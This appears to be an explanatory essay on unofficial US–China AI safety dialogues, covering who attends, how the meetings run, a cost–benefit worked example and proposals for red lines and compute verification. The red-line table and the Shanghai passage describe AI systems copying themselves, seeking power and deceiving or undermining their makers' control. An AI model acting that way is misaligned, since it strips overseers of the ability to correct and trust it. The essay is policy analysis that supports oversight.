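# Do unofficial AI safety dialogues reduce risk or mainly provide cover?

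## What unofficial AI safety dialogues are and who takes part

Unofficial AI safety dialogues are private meetings at which scientists, former officials, policy researchers and company employees from rival countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most involve people from the United States and China, which lead the world in building it. The participants speak for themselves. Some sign joint statements, but they cannot bind a government to them.

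Think tanks and universities have run informal meetings like these for decades, on nuclear arms, climate and many other subjects, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Organisers tend to cite nuclear arms control as the precedent. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who run such events, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) argue that international networks of experts seem to have helped governments cooperate on nuclear weapons and might do the same for AI.

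"AI safety" here mostly means preventing catastrophes, such as an AI system acting against its makers' intentions or a terrorist using one to design a pathogen. English speakers distinguish AI safety (preventing harm that AI systems cause through accident or misuse) from AI security (protecting the systems themselves from attack). Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, explains in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that the Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both. American and Chinese speakers can therefore use the same term while thinking of different problems.

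### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track I talks, officials speak with the authority of their governments. The American and Chinese governments held one such dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold another for two years, a gap that *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls remarkable. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, and official teams discussed AI that September, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for a communication line for AI incidents, but that the September summit produced no formal AI agreement.

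*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) defines Track II as "non-governmental, informal, and unofficial contacts" between private citizens or groups. One example is the dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants may know ministers well, and may have worked for them until recently, but everyone understands that they speak in a personal capacity.

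Track 1.5 talks fall between the two. They are unofficial, but some serving officials attend in a private capacity. One series, founded in 2023, is called the China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue. At its third session, in Beijing in August 2026, representatives of Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met an American side that included the Asia Society, a New York non-profit. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists AI on the agenda alongside trade and political trust.

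Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues are harder to tell apart when Chinese participants are involved. Guest and colleagues expect people from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. Their main example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which builds frontier models with money from the central and municipal governments and which, they suggest, arguably has no American equivalent. The academy's chairman signed a statement at a scientists' dialogue in 2024, formally as a private expert. The Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, had the same imbalance, with Soviet members closer to their government than American ones. Guest and colleagues note that close government ties may limit what Chinese experts can say and affect how others interpret it, but they do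 not think this is a reason to exclude them.

### Who organises them

Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought together two teams of experts on national security and technology. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) records that the teams kept meeting through the pandemic and a change of US president. They mainly discuss how AI might push two militaries into a fight that neither wanted. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast transcript, the American participants R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, both former US officials, describe a newer worry, which they also hear from the Chinese side, that hackers or terrorists with no state backing will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Edelman says the dialogue has survived because of mutual interest, since neither government trusts the other. Hass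 says that meetings can seem to achieve nothing before a sudden step forward. Little of this reaches the public, though the teams have produced a bilingual glossary of AI terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) counts the glossary among the main pieces of infrastructure shared by the two countries' researchers.

Scientists run a very different kind of event. Four of them convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Further meetings followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants discuss the loss of human control over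 advanced AI and its use for mass harm, and they usually publish a signed statement. The Beijing statement proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) place these meetings alongside official efforts such as the Bletchley Declaration, which the American and Chinese governments both signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023. "Scientists" is a loose label, because the signatories include a former Irish president, a former senior Chinese diplomat, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and a researcher from the American company Anthropic.

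Other meetings were meant to include company staff. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, with no public announcement. In 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held a meeting in Singapore that company staff also attended. Scott Singer (2026), who convenes Track II dialogues for Carnegie, argues that no time is good for US–China diplomacy on AI, but that 2026 is much better than 2024.

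Organizers want companies to take part because private firms, with help from universities, invented this technology, and, as Edelman points out, no state has a monopoly on it. A retired general can explain how an army would react to an AI-driven cyberattack, but people who train models know what they can do before the public does. That knowledge also makes company staff awkward guests, because the other side would like to have it. Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting* relays a New York Times report that in April 2026 Anthropic refused to give Beijing access to a model it considered too risky to release.

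AI is also discussed in some dialogues about trade and the economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit involved in exchanges with China since 1972, runs a Track II on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth session, held over four days in Beijing in October 2025, covered semiconductors among other topics. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has a similar dialogue on economics. Whether to count such meetings as AI safety dialogues is a judgment call, which makes tallies of these dialogues less reliable.

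Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, but he gives no list or starting date. Concordia's May 2024 report found eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues on AI since 2022. It appears to count series rather than individual meetings, since it describes the scientists' dialogues as one although they had met twice by then. If the counting rules have stayed the same, the number has grown by half in a little over two years. Only two of the eight dealt mainly with frontier AI safety, meaning the risks of the most capable models. At the time, the United States and China alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. The field is therefore small, and 12 is best treated as a rough, secondhand count that probably overstates the number of dialogues about catastrophic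 risk.

According to the 2024 report, most participants were foreign policy and military experts. Fewer were academic scientists or came from industry, and few specialised in neighbouring fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. The scientists' dialogues, which involved Turing Award winners and published declarations, were not typical, though they get much of the attention.

### How a meeting runs

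Each organiser runs these dialogues differently. The guide by Guest and colleagues recommends good practice, which real meetings follow only in part. It was written by supporters of such dialogues, one of whom, Fynn Heide, co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which organises the scientists' dialogues. However, it also has a chapter on how a dialogue could backfire.

The guide recommends non-partisan funders, so that neither Americans nor Chinese see the event as the other side's project. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both philanthropic organizations, have funded the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

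Organisers invite people who they expect will engage constructively and keep to the rules. For a meeting about runaway AI, they want mostly people with technical training. Including people from third countries, such as Canada and Singapore, helps the meeting feel less like a contest between two powers. Organisers also have to balance inviting the same people again, which builds trust, against inviting new ones, which helps more people get to know each other. Guest and colleagues think the right balance varies from case to case.

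The guide suggests meeting in a place on fair terms with both countries, such as Switzerland or Singapore. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met in neutral countries. In May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, another group of American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Neutrality is only a preference, though. Two of the four scientists' dialogues took place in China, as did the 2025 session on the digital economy.

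Organisers decide beforehand what participants may disclose. They usually adopt the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Some also keep the guest list private, which encourages nervous people to come but makes it harder for outsiders to judge who was there. As a compromise, others publish some of the names. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who attended several dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that under such rules people "can talk about sensitive issues more candidly" and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public.

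The sessions are meant to feel more like a research seminar than a negotiation. Facilitators supply technical findings that some participants may not know, and step in when two people are talking past each other. Interpreters and shared glossaries help with language differences. When the full group gets stuck, organisers split it into working groups, where it is easier to find a position everyone can accept. Meals and walks matter too, because the dialogues are partly meant to help participants get to know each other. Guest and Williams suggest topics that experts can discuss without revealing much: how to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, which risks need an international answer, and what regulators in each country have learned. They advise more care with technical safety methods, because some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful, including to a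 rival's military.

Some dialogues end with a published statement, while others keep their results private. Guest and colleagues argue for publishing because each side has less reason to take precautions if it thinks the other does not care about the risks, and a joint statement shows both that the concern is shared. The scientists' dialogues publish a statement every time. The digital economy dialogue keeps its discussions off the record, but the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the agreed points and the delegates. Brookings and Tsinghua have mostly kept their work private, which Brookings explains partly as a way to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly.

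Participants then brief officials, which is the least visible step and perhaps the most important. At the Beijing scientists' dialogue in March 2024, participants discussed technical and policy questions and agreed their statement on the first day, then presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. In Venice that September, a group of policymakers joined on the second day. Governments also bring ideas to unofficial dialogues. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, "we floated some ideas" in Track II meetings about how to restart them, then took the results back into formal channels. Her example concerns military communication, not AI, but it shows how the process works. Edelman, who has also sat on the government side, says that officials have no time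 for dialogues a hundred hours long and rely on outsiders for the detailed thinking. Officials can also deny any connection with the outcome. That is useful to governments, but it makes it very hard for anyone else to establish whether an idea in a policy came from a particular meeting.

### What the dispute is about

Supporters say that these dialogues lower the risk of a catastrophe by building relationships that would help in a crisis and working out ideas that officials can later use. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, credits the dialogues' statements with informing official negotiations. Sceptics doubt that people without power can change much. Whether the dialogues do harm is a separate question, because the same meeting could calm a future crisis and leak something valuable to a rival. Critics worry that secrets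 will be lost, that those who attend will damage their careers and credibility, and that a government will gain respectability when well-known scientists visit its officials.

Even a dialogue that does some good and no direct harm might not be worth holding if something better would happen without it. Kimmel, who favours talks, concedes that governments on both sides may like to talk and do nothing, because talking makes them look responsible and can delay binding rules. Critics suspect the same of unofficial meetings. Defenders answer that without these meetings the two sides would often not have talked at all, as in the two years after Geneva. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economics dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that such talks can "buy time" and prepare the ground for official ones, but that "they're not going to solve the giant problems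 on their own".

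## The case for dialogue as cheap insurance against a crisis

Some supporters of unofficial dialogue between the United States and China see it as cheap insurance. A meeting requires plane tickets, hotel rooms and the time of some busy people, while a war that starts because one side mistakes an AI failure for an attack could kill millions. These supporters do not expect dialogue to end the rivalry between the two countries. They argue that regular meetings are worth the money if they make such a war even slightly less likely, and that little is wasted if they achieve nothing.

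Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, made this case to DefenseScoop in May 2024, shortly before flying to a Track II meeting in Thailand. He asked why anyone would not want unofficial talks to inform the official ones when autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command were at issue. He admitted he can be cynical about such talks.

On Brookings' podcast in July 2026, Edelman pointed to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow sometimes managed to discuss security despite their other disagreements. Mutual interest has been enough to sustain seven years of Brookings–Tsinghua talks, so the argument holds even without goodwill, as long as Beijing wants to avoid an accidental war as much as Washington does. Edelman was struck to hear people in Beijing complain that the technology is moving faster than their government, as Americans have complained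 about theirs for years.

### How the talks could help

An expert who has met the same counterpart repeatedly knows whom to call when something goes wrong and has some idea how seriously to take the reply. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014) reviewed a series of Pentagon-funded nuclear dialogues. Wheeler thought repeat participants might build professional relationships and perhaps some trust, though counterintelligence and export control rules made it hard for both sides to stay in touch.

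A contact abroad is useful in a crisis only if that person can reach someone with power. On the American side, this happens informally. A former senior American official who attended the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop anonymously that former officials visit their old colleagues and "debrief over a beer", and hoped that the Chinese did something similar. Wheeler's account suggests that the Chinese are better organised. They told Americans that they hold coordination sessions before meetings, and several Chinese organisations specialise in passing messages between officials and foreign experts. But he also found Beijing reluctant to send its best-connected strategists, so an American's Chinese contact may be someone who only relays messages.

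Building a shared vocabulary takes longer than getting acquainted. David Santoro runs the Pacific Forum, a Hawaii think tank that has organised US–China nuclear talks since the 2000s. Santoro (2022) recalls in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the early rounds were unfocused and that the Chinese mostly delivered prepared talking points. Then the two sides noticed that they were using words differently. To the Chinese experts, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they refused to say that China was modernising its arsenal to strengthen deterrence. The two sides paused their policy debate to write lexicons, but they could not settle every term. Americans take "strategic stability" to mean preventing nuclear crises and arms races, while the Chinese use it to cover the whole of foreign policy.

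Military AI has the same problem. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that an American might say "system" where the Chinese term translates as "platform", and that the two sides talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing. That work could matter a good deal in a crisis, because a warning is short and its author has no time to check how the other side will read it.

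Participants also hope to learn what the other government intends. Reuters reported that in Shanghai in March 2024, Chinese scholars and former officers told an American team that China could win a conventional war over Taiwan and would not resort to nuclear threats. That assurance is hard to judge, because the Pentagon had said the previous October that China would consider using nuclear weapons if defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule, and the Chinese delegates would not discuss the details of their country's nuclear build-up. The Americans learned something about Beijing from what it was content for them to hear, but they could not be sure what it would do. Wheeler reached a similar view ten years earlier, finding that such talks add to American understanding slowly and modestly and do not reveal what China wants to keep hidden.

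Governments sometimes use these visits to learn what the other side thinks. A week before Biden met Xi in November 2023, a half dozen retired American officers, including a former NATO commander and a former head of the National Security Agency, met retired Chinese officers in Beijing. According to The Wire China (2024), Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to sound out the Chinese side.

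Officials can also use unofficial dialogues to try out ideas that they may later disown. A diplomat who floats a proposal can look weak or seem to commit the government, but governments keep what Edelman calls "total deniability" when a professor floats it. He saw something similar in a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments could adopt in full, in part or not at all. The drawback is that governments can easily ignore such ideas. Americans who took part in the nuclear dialogues told Wheeler that one of the main shortcomings was poor follow-up, both between rounds and in turning even modest ideas into government action.

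Finally, unofficial contact may serve as insurance by continuing after official contact stops. Some evidence supports this. In 2008 the Chinese and American militaries held their first nuclear dialogue, in Washington, then discontinued it because Beijing objected to American arms sales to Taiwan. China-US Focus records that Track II and Track 1.5 talks were under way when the Obama administration returned to the subject in 2010. Santoro also remembers that arms sales made unofficial meetings tense but never stopped the work.

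### The Thailand meeting

The meeting in Thailand in May 2024 was part of a series that began discussing AI in about 2018. By 2020 the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They then moved on to testing, and the Americans went to Thailand hoping to finish a set of proposed standards. The Americans met Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to do so again on their return.

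The most useful thing they described to DefenseScoop was a role-playing exercise from earlier in the series. Two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, face each other when a weapon belonging to one hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The country that owns the weapon has to prove that an algorithm went wrong and nobody ordered the attack. The players concluded that in a tense moment nobody would believe this explanation unless the two sides had already worked extensively on safety standards and making their systems transparent. The anonymous former official said this was an eye-opener for the Chinese, who had preferred to discuss broad principles.

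The group then discussed what should happen after an accident. Neither China nor the United States would let the other's investigators lead an inquiry into one of its weapons. So each country needs some other reason to believe that its rival will find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until engineers have fixed it. The group was drafting standards for such inquiries. Presidents are unlikely to find time at a summit for such a small, practical problem.

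The same official recalled an earlier argument about acceptable error rates. A Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether he could accept a 25% risk of an accident, he asked what the result would be: "One dead American?" He may have been joking. Defenders of dialogue can fairly argue that it is better to learn about such a difference in a meeting than after a crash. But the story comes from one anonymous American, with no Chinese account to compare, and it doesn't include whether the two sides ever agreed on a number.

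The former official also made a much larger claim, that without Track II dialogues AI would probably not have been on the list of agreed outcomes from the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023, because somebody had to make officials comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is plausible but impossible to check. Even if unofficial experts did help put AI in front of the presidents, they did not get the two governments to agree on what to discuss at the official AI talks that followed in Geneva. Hass calls those talks "shambolic" and says the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

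### When official channels failed

House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. China responded on 5 August with eight measures, listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled talks between theatre commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on military safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs. The visit made an existing problem worse. American officials said China had turned down or ignored more than a dozen Defense Department requests since 2021, according to The Washington Times (2023).

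Six months later an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was for spying, and Beijing said it was for studying the weather. The Pentagon's spokesman told the South China Morning Post that it had asked "immediately after" the shootdown for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, AP (2023) reported.

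Under a 2008 agreement on a US-China military hotline, either side can request a call, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. The equipment worked, and David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, told AP that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. On anything sensitive, he said, they promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. During a confrontation at sea in March 2009, a former Pentagon adviser recalled, the phone in Beijing "just rang", and the two militaries spoke about a day later.

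AP's report gives two reasons for this. Chinese political leaders decide slowly and together, so a general can't improvise on the phone. They also suspect that Americans want hotlines so that the United States can provoke China and then talk its way out of the consequences. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the two sides also disagree about where the danger comes from, and Beijing sees the American military presence near China as the main source.

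Sarah Beran recalls that in 2022 American officials used Track II meetings to float ideas for restarting military talks. She was well placed to know, and her account shows that unofficial contacts continued during the freeze, but not that they shortened it. Military talks had still not resumed in mid-2023.

There is less evidence from the balloon crisis. The George H. W. Bush Foundation for U.S.-China Relations (2023) and an institute at Peking University convened scholars and former diplomats on 16 February, twelve days after the shootdown, to discuss how to stop relations getting worse. The foundation reports no effect on either government. There is no public evidence that anyone outside government got a message through in the hours when Austin could not reach Wei, or that an unofficial contact calmed either crisis. Deniable conversations leave few traces, so the lack of evidence is only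 a weak sign that nothing happened, but supporters cannot cite either episode as a success.

Supporters of dialogue do have an older example. Shi's *As US-China ties hit new lows, are diplomatic backchannels still effective?* describes the visits Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger made to Beijing in late 1989, after the Tiananmen Square killings, when official American policy banned high-level contact. But Nixon was a former president and Kissinger had been his national security adviser, and they travelled with the sitting president's blessing. A machine-learning professor would not have received the same welcome. The visits also came months after the killings. Analysts told Shi that unofficial channels have since lost much of their effect because Washington and Beijing no longer have a common rival.

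This suggests that unofficial contact is most likely to help during a long freeze in official relations, when there is time to carry an idea from one capital to the other. An AI-driven cyberattack on a power grid might leave only hours to do that.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to show why the insurance argument is attractive and how easily it could fail. Every number here is invented.

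- The dialogue costs $2 million a year.
- The chance of a serious US–China crisis over AI is 1% a year.
- In such a crisis, there is a 0.5% chance that a contact made through the dialogue prevents disaster when nothing else would have.
- The disaster would cost $100 billion.

The expected loss averted each year is 1% × 0.5% × $100 billion, or $5 million. After subtracting the cost, the dialogue is worth $3 million a year. It would still break even if the contact helped in only one crisis out of 500. The argument is appealing because almost anyone can believe the contact would help that often.

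The dialogue could also do harm. Someone might leak something valuable, or American officials might relax because of a false assurance. With the numbers above, the expected net benefit turns negative once the expected harm exceeds $3 million a year. That threshold is lower if the contact is less likely to help.

| Chance that the contact prevents disaster in a crisis | Yearly net value with no harm | With $1 million of yearly harm | With $4 million of yearly harm |
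|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +$3 million | +$2 million | −$1 million |
| 0.25% | +$0.5 million | −$0.5 million | −$3.5 million |
| 0.1% | −$1 million | −$2 million | −$5 million |

The $3 million margin would disappear if the dialogue raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by just 0.003 percentage points, a change too small for anyone to measure in either direction. A low budget therefore doesn't by itself show that a dialogue is a good bet, because the same huge loss that makes the meetings look cheap also magnifies any harm they do. Supporters also need reasons to think that the dialogue does more good than harm, which means looking at what the participants discuss and who hears about it afterwards.

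### Where the comparison with insurance breaks down

Unofficial dialogue is less dependable than insurance because participants have no obligation to reply to each other. An insurance policy sets out what it covers, and a customer can sue an insurer that refuses to pay. A Chinese expert whose institute depends on the state may well stop replying just when the state stops taking calls. The unofficial channel is a poor backup if the same political order closes both.

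Something close to this happened to the nuclear dialogues. They had gone well enough that Chinese officers who dealt with nuclear weapons began to attend, but then relations soured. Santoro writes that the Chinese participants became much less senior and lower in quality from 2018, and that much of the funding dried up as a result. Reuters adds that the Trump administration withdrew its money in 2019, after which the nuclear talks stalled for five years. During that gap, researchers found evidence that China was rapidly expanding its arsenal. Both governments had helped to interrupt the talks while the risk was growing.

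Santoro organises these dialogues and wants more of them, but he thinks it is probably impossible to say whether the nuclear talks influenced either government. He notes that American and Russian experts also had networks, which neither prevented nor limited the collapse in relations between their countries. He therefore sees little point in reviving unofficial dialogues unless they push towards official ones. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have a better record of survival, but no AI crisis has yet tested them.

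Insurers also worry that insured customers will take more risks. Chinese leaders are suspicious of hotlines for much the same reason. They worry that Americans may sail closer to the Chinese coast if they expect to be able to explain themselves afterwards. Someone in Beijing who believes this has a reason to keep every crisis contact weak, including unofficial ones.

### What is left for unofficial contacts to do

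In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an official channel for AI incidents, along with a memorandum on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still said that a coming dialogue in Shenzhen would create the alert line, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

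Once the official channel works, an outsider's knowledge of whom to call will be less valuable. In the worked example, if the official channel would have done half of what the unofficial contact could do, the contact's chance of making the difference falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. Yearly harm of $500,000 is then enough to cancel the benefit.

Kimmel fears that Beijing could leave an AI hotline unanswered, as it did the defence line in 2023. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) had already called such a hotline "of questionable value" for that reason, and expected the most productive talks on military AI to take place in Track II. Experts cannot make a minister answer the phone, but they may still be able to meet if the line stays silent for months. They can also bring in company engineers, who might notice a dangerous failure before any official does.

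The dialogues would be more useful before a crisis. The new channel will let one government tell another that its AI has malfunctioned and that it meant no harm. In the Green-Land exercise, nobody believed that message. For it to be credible, the two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as an incident, what records to keep and what would prove that an algorithm was at fault. The group that went to Thailand had started work on some of these questions two years before the governments agreed to set up the channel.

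## The case for dialogue as a source of verification and red-line proposals

Supporters also value unofficial dialogues as a source of new ideas, such as the Thailand group's draft standards for accident inquiries. On this view, scientists meeting privately can do work that governments have neglected: deciding which AI capabilities nobody should build, and working out how one country could check that another is keeping its word. Officials can then adopt whatever they find useful. Outsiders can check this claim more easily than the insurance argument, because some dialogues publish dated statements that anyone can compare with earlier research and later government texts.

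### Why governments might use ideas from outside

Outside experts have time that officials lack, and their proposals are not binding. Brookings says its dialogue with Tsinghua has explored issues before the two governments had fully developed their positions. The teams had met 11 times by January 2025, according to Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a webinar transcript.

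Participants spent some of that time on basic questions that a minister would not have time for. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who joined the terminology group in September 2023, told the webinar that everyone agreed on the need to manage AI's risks, but the group repeatedly had to ask what those risks were. Some turned out to be familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, hoped its ideas would spread. He said norms against nuclear proliferation began between two superpowers and later reached other countries, so it made sense to begin with the two leading AI powers.

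Dialogues can also draw on people who build the technology. According to IDAIS, the scientists' dialogue series, ByteDance's head of research signed its Beijing statement in 2024, and Zhipu's chief scientist signed its Venice statement.

The same freedom makes it easy to ask for too much. In Beijing, the scientists called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but nobody in the room had to provide the money.

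An idea loses detail at each stage between research and policy. A researcher publishes a method, and someone who knows the paper, perhaps its author, explains it at a private meeting. The participants reduce it to a sentence that both Chinese and American scientists will sign, then present that sentence to officials. One of those officials may eventually put something similar into a communiqué.

### The Beijing red lines

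At the first scientists' dialogue, in October 2023, participants asked for red lines that would require any AI system that crossed them to be shut down, along with every copy. They also wanted developers of the most advanced models to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* from CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

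The following March, in Beijing, the group proposed five red lines. The table paraphrases them from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and adds a problem a tester would face with each.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | A problem for testers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Does a click on "approve all" count as explicit approval? |
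| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | How much is undue? |
| Weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Is the comparison with a search engine or with an expert? |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious, and how can anyone test this without a real victim? |
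| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | What if it is misleading the tester? |

The cyberattack red line bans an ability, so a model capable of such an attack would break it even if it never carried one out. The power-seeking line bans conduct, which no test before release could rule out. Governments would have to settle such points before they could use the list as a treaty.

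To enforce the lines, the scientists also proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Developers would have to show convincingly, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines.

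Some of what the dialogues proposed already existed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the day before the first scientists' dialogue published its statement, required American developers to report their largest training runs. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had let outside evaluators test whether the model could replicate itself. The Beijing group added a single list of five dangers, signed by senior Chinese and Western scientists.

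The IDAIS organisers report that the Chinese officials who heard the proposal were enthusiastic, but that enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. A year later, the World Economic Forum (2025) proposed red lines on self-replication, computer break-ins and weapons of mass destruction, and noted that the Beijing statement had explored a similar concept. Because the forum is not a government, this shows only that the idea was spreading among people who write about policy.

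### Verification in Venice, and what followed

Participants met in Venice in September 2024 to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes starting at the national level. Each country's regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Independent auditors would get enough access to the company's staff, systems and records to check its claims.

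The signatories wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research into verification methods. These would first let a state confirm a developer's test results, and might eventually let it confirm another state's declarations of large training runs. The signatories suggested studying independent audits, software that keeps an audit trail, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They did not explain how any of these would work, so the statement is best read as a request for research.

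In July 2025 the scientists met in Shanghai, where they discussed AI deception and warned that some systems already showed an ability and tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. This comes close to the red line on deception from Beijing. According to the organisers' summary, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on that month's World AI Conference, also records a call for research into systems that are safe by design.

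The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was more practical and less concerned with verification. Its participants predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints their statement in both languages. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises. They also proposed identity checks for users of the most dangerous models, mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and a national capacity to test models in each leading AI country.

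The London group also wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. If so, some systems had come close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks, or crossed it. The scientists recommended controlling who could use such systems and giving defenders a head start. This is sensible advice for 2026, but it retreats from saying that no AI system should have the ability at all. The London statement also proposes no way for China and the United States to check each other, 19 months after the scientists asked for research into one.

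### How one country might check another

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), Biden's national security adviser, writes that an algorithm, unlike missiles and warheads, has no signature that an inspector can detect. Discerning everything it can do is harder still, he adds. Most verification proposals therefore start with the computers.

One method is for each country to declare its large data centres and training runs, then let inspectors compare the declarations with chip sales, electricity use and what they find on site. This could work because the largest training runs need thousands of chips to finish in a practical time. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, 10,000 in about 290 days, and 100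 in nearly 80 years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small computer rooms and concentrate on buildings that use as much power as a town.

The weak point is the middle of that range, because 10,000 chips are easier to hide than 100,000. Better algorithms also let developers build the same model with less computing power, so a threshold that works one year may miss dangerous models the next. China would also have to list its chips, including any imported in breach of American export controls, and Beijing might refuse for that reason alone.

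Another approach uses the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that a chip's built-in software should occasionally save a record of the model held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a log of each training run. An inspector could later pick some chips, read their records and check them against the log, partly by repeating pieces of the training. An undeclared project would escape detection only if the inspector happened to pick other chips.

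Random inspections can reliably detect undeclared work only if every chip is on the inspector's list and nobody has tampered with the records. Under those conditions, if 1% of a country's chips are doing undeclared work, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But inspectors would miss a warehouse of unlisted chips, so on-chip records still depend on tracking chip sales. Chinese officials would also have to accept monitoring software on chips that American companies designed, and they would reasonably wonder what else the software did.

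Neither method shows whether a model is dangerous. To find out, evaluators whom both countries accept would have to test it, perhaps by asking it to plan a cyberattack on a mock network. The developer could keep the model on its own computers and give the evaluators only enough access to run the tests. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to show that the tested model is the one on sale. If the weights changed, the fingerprint would too.

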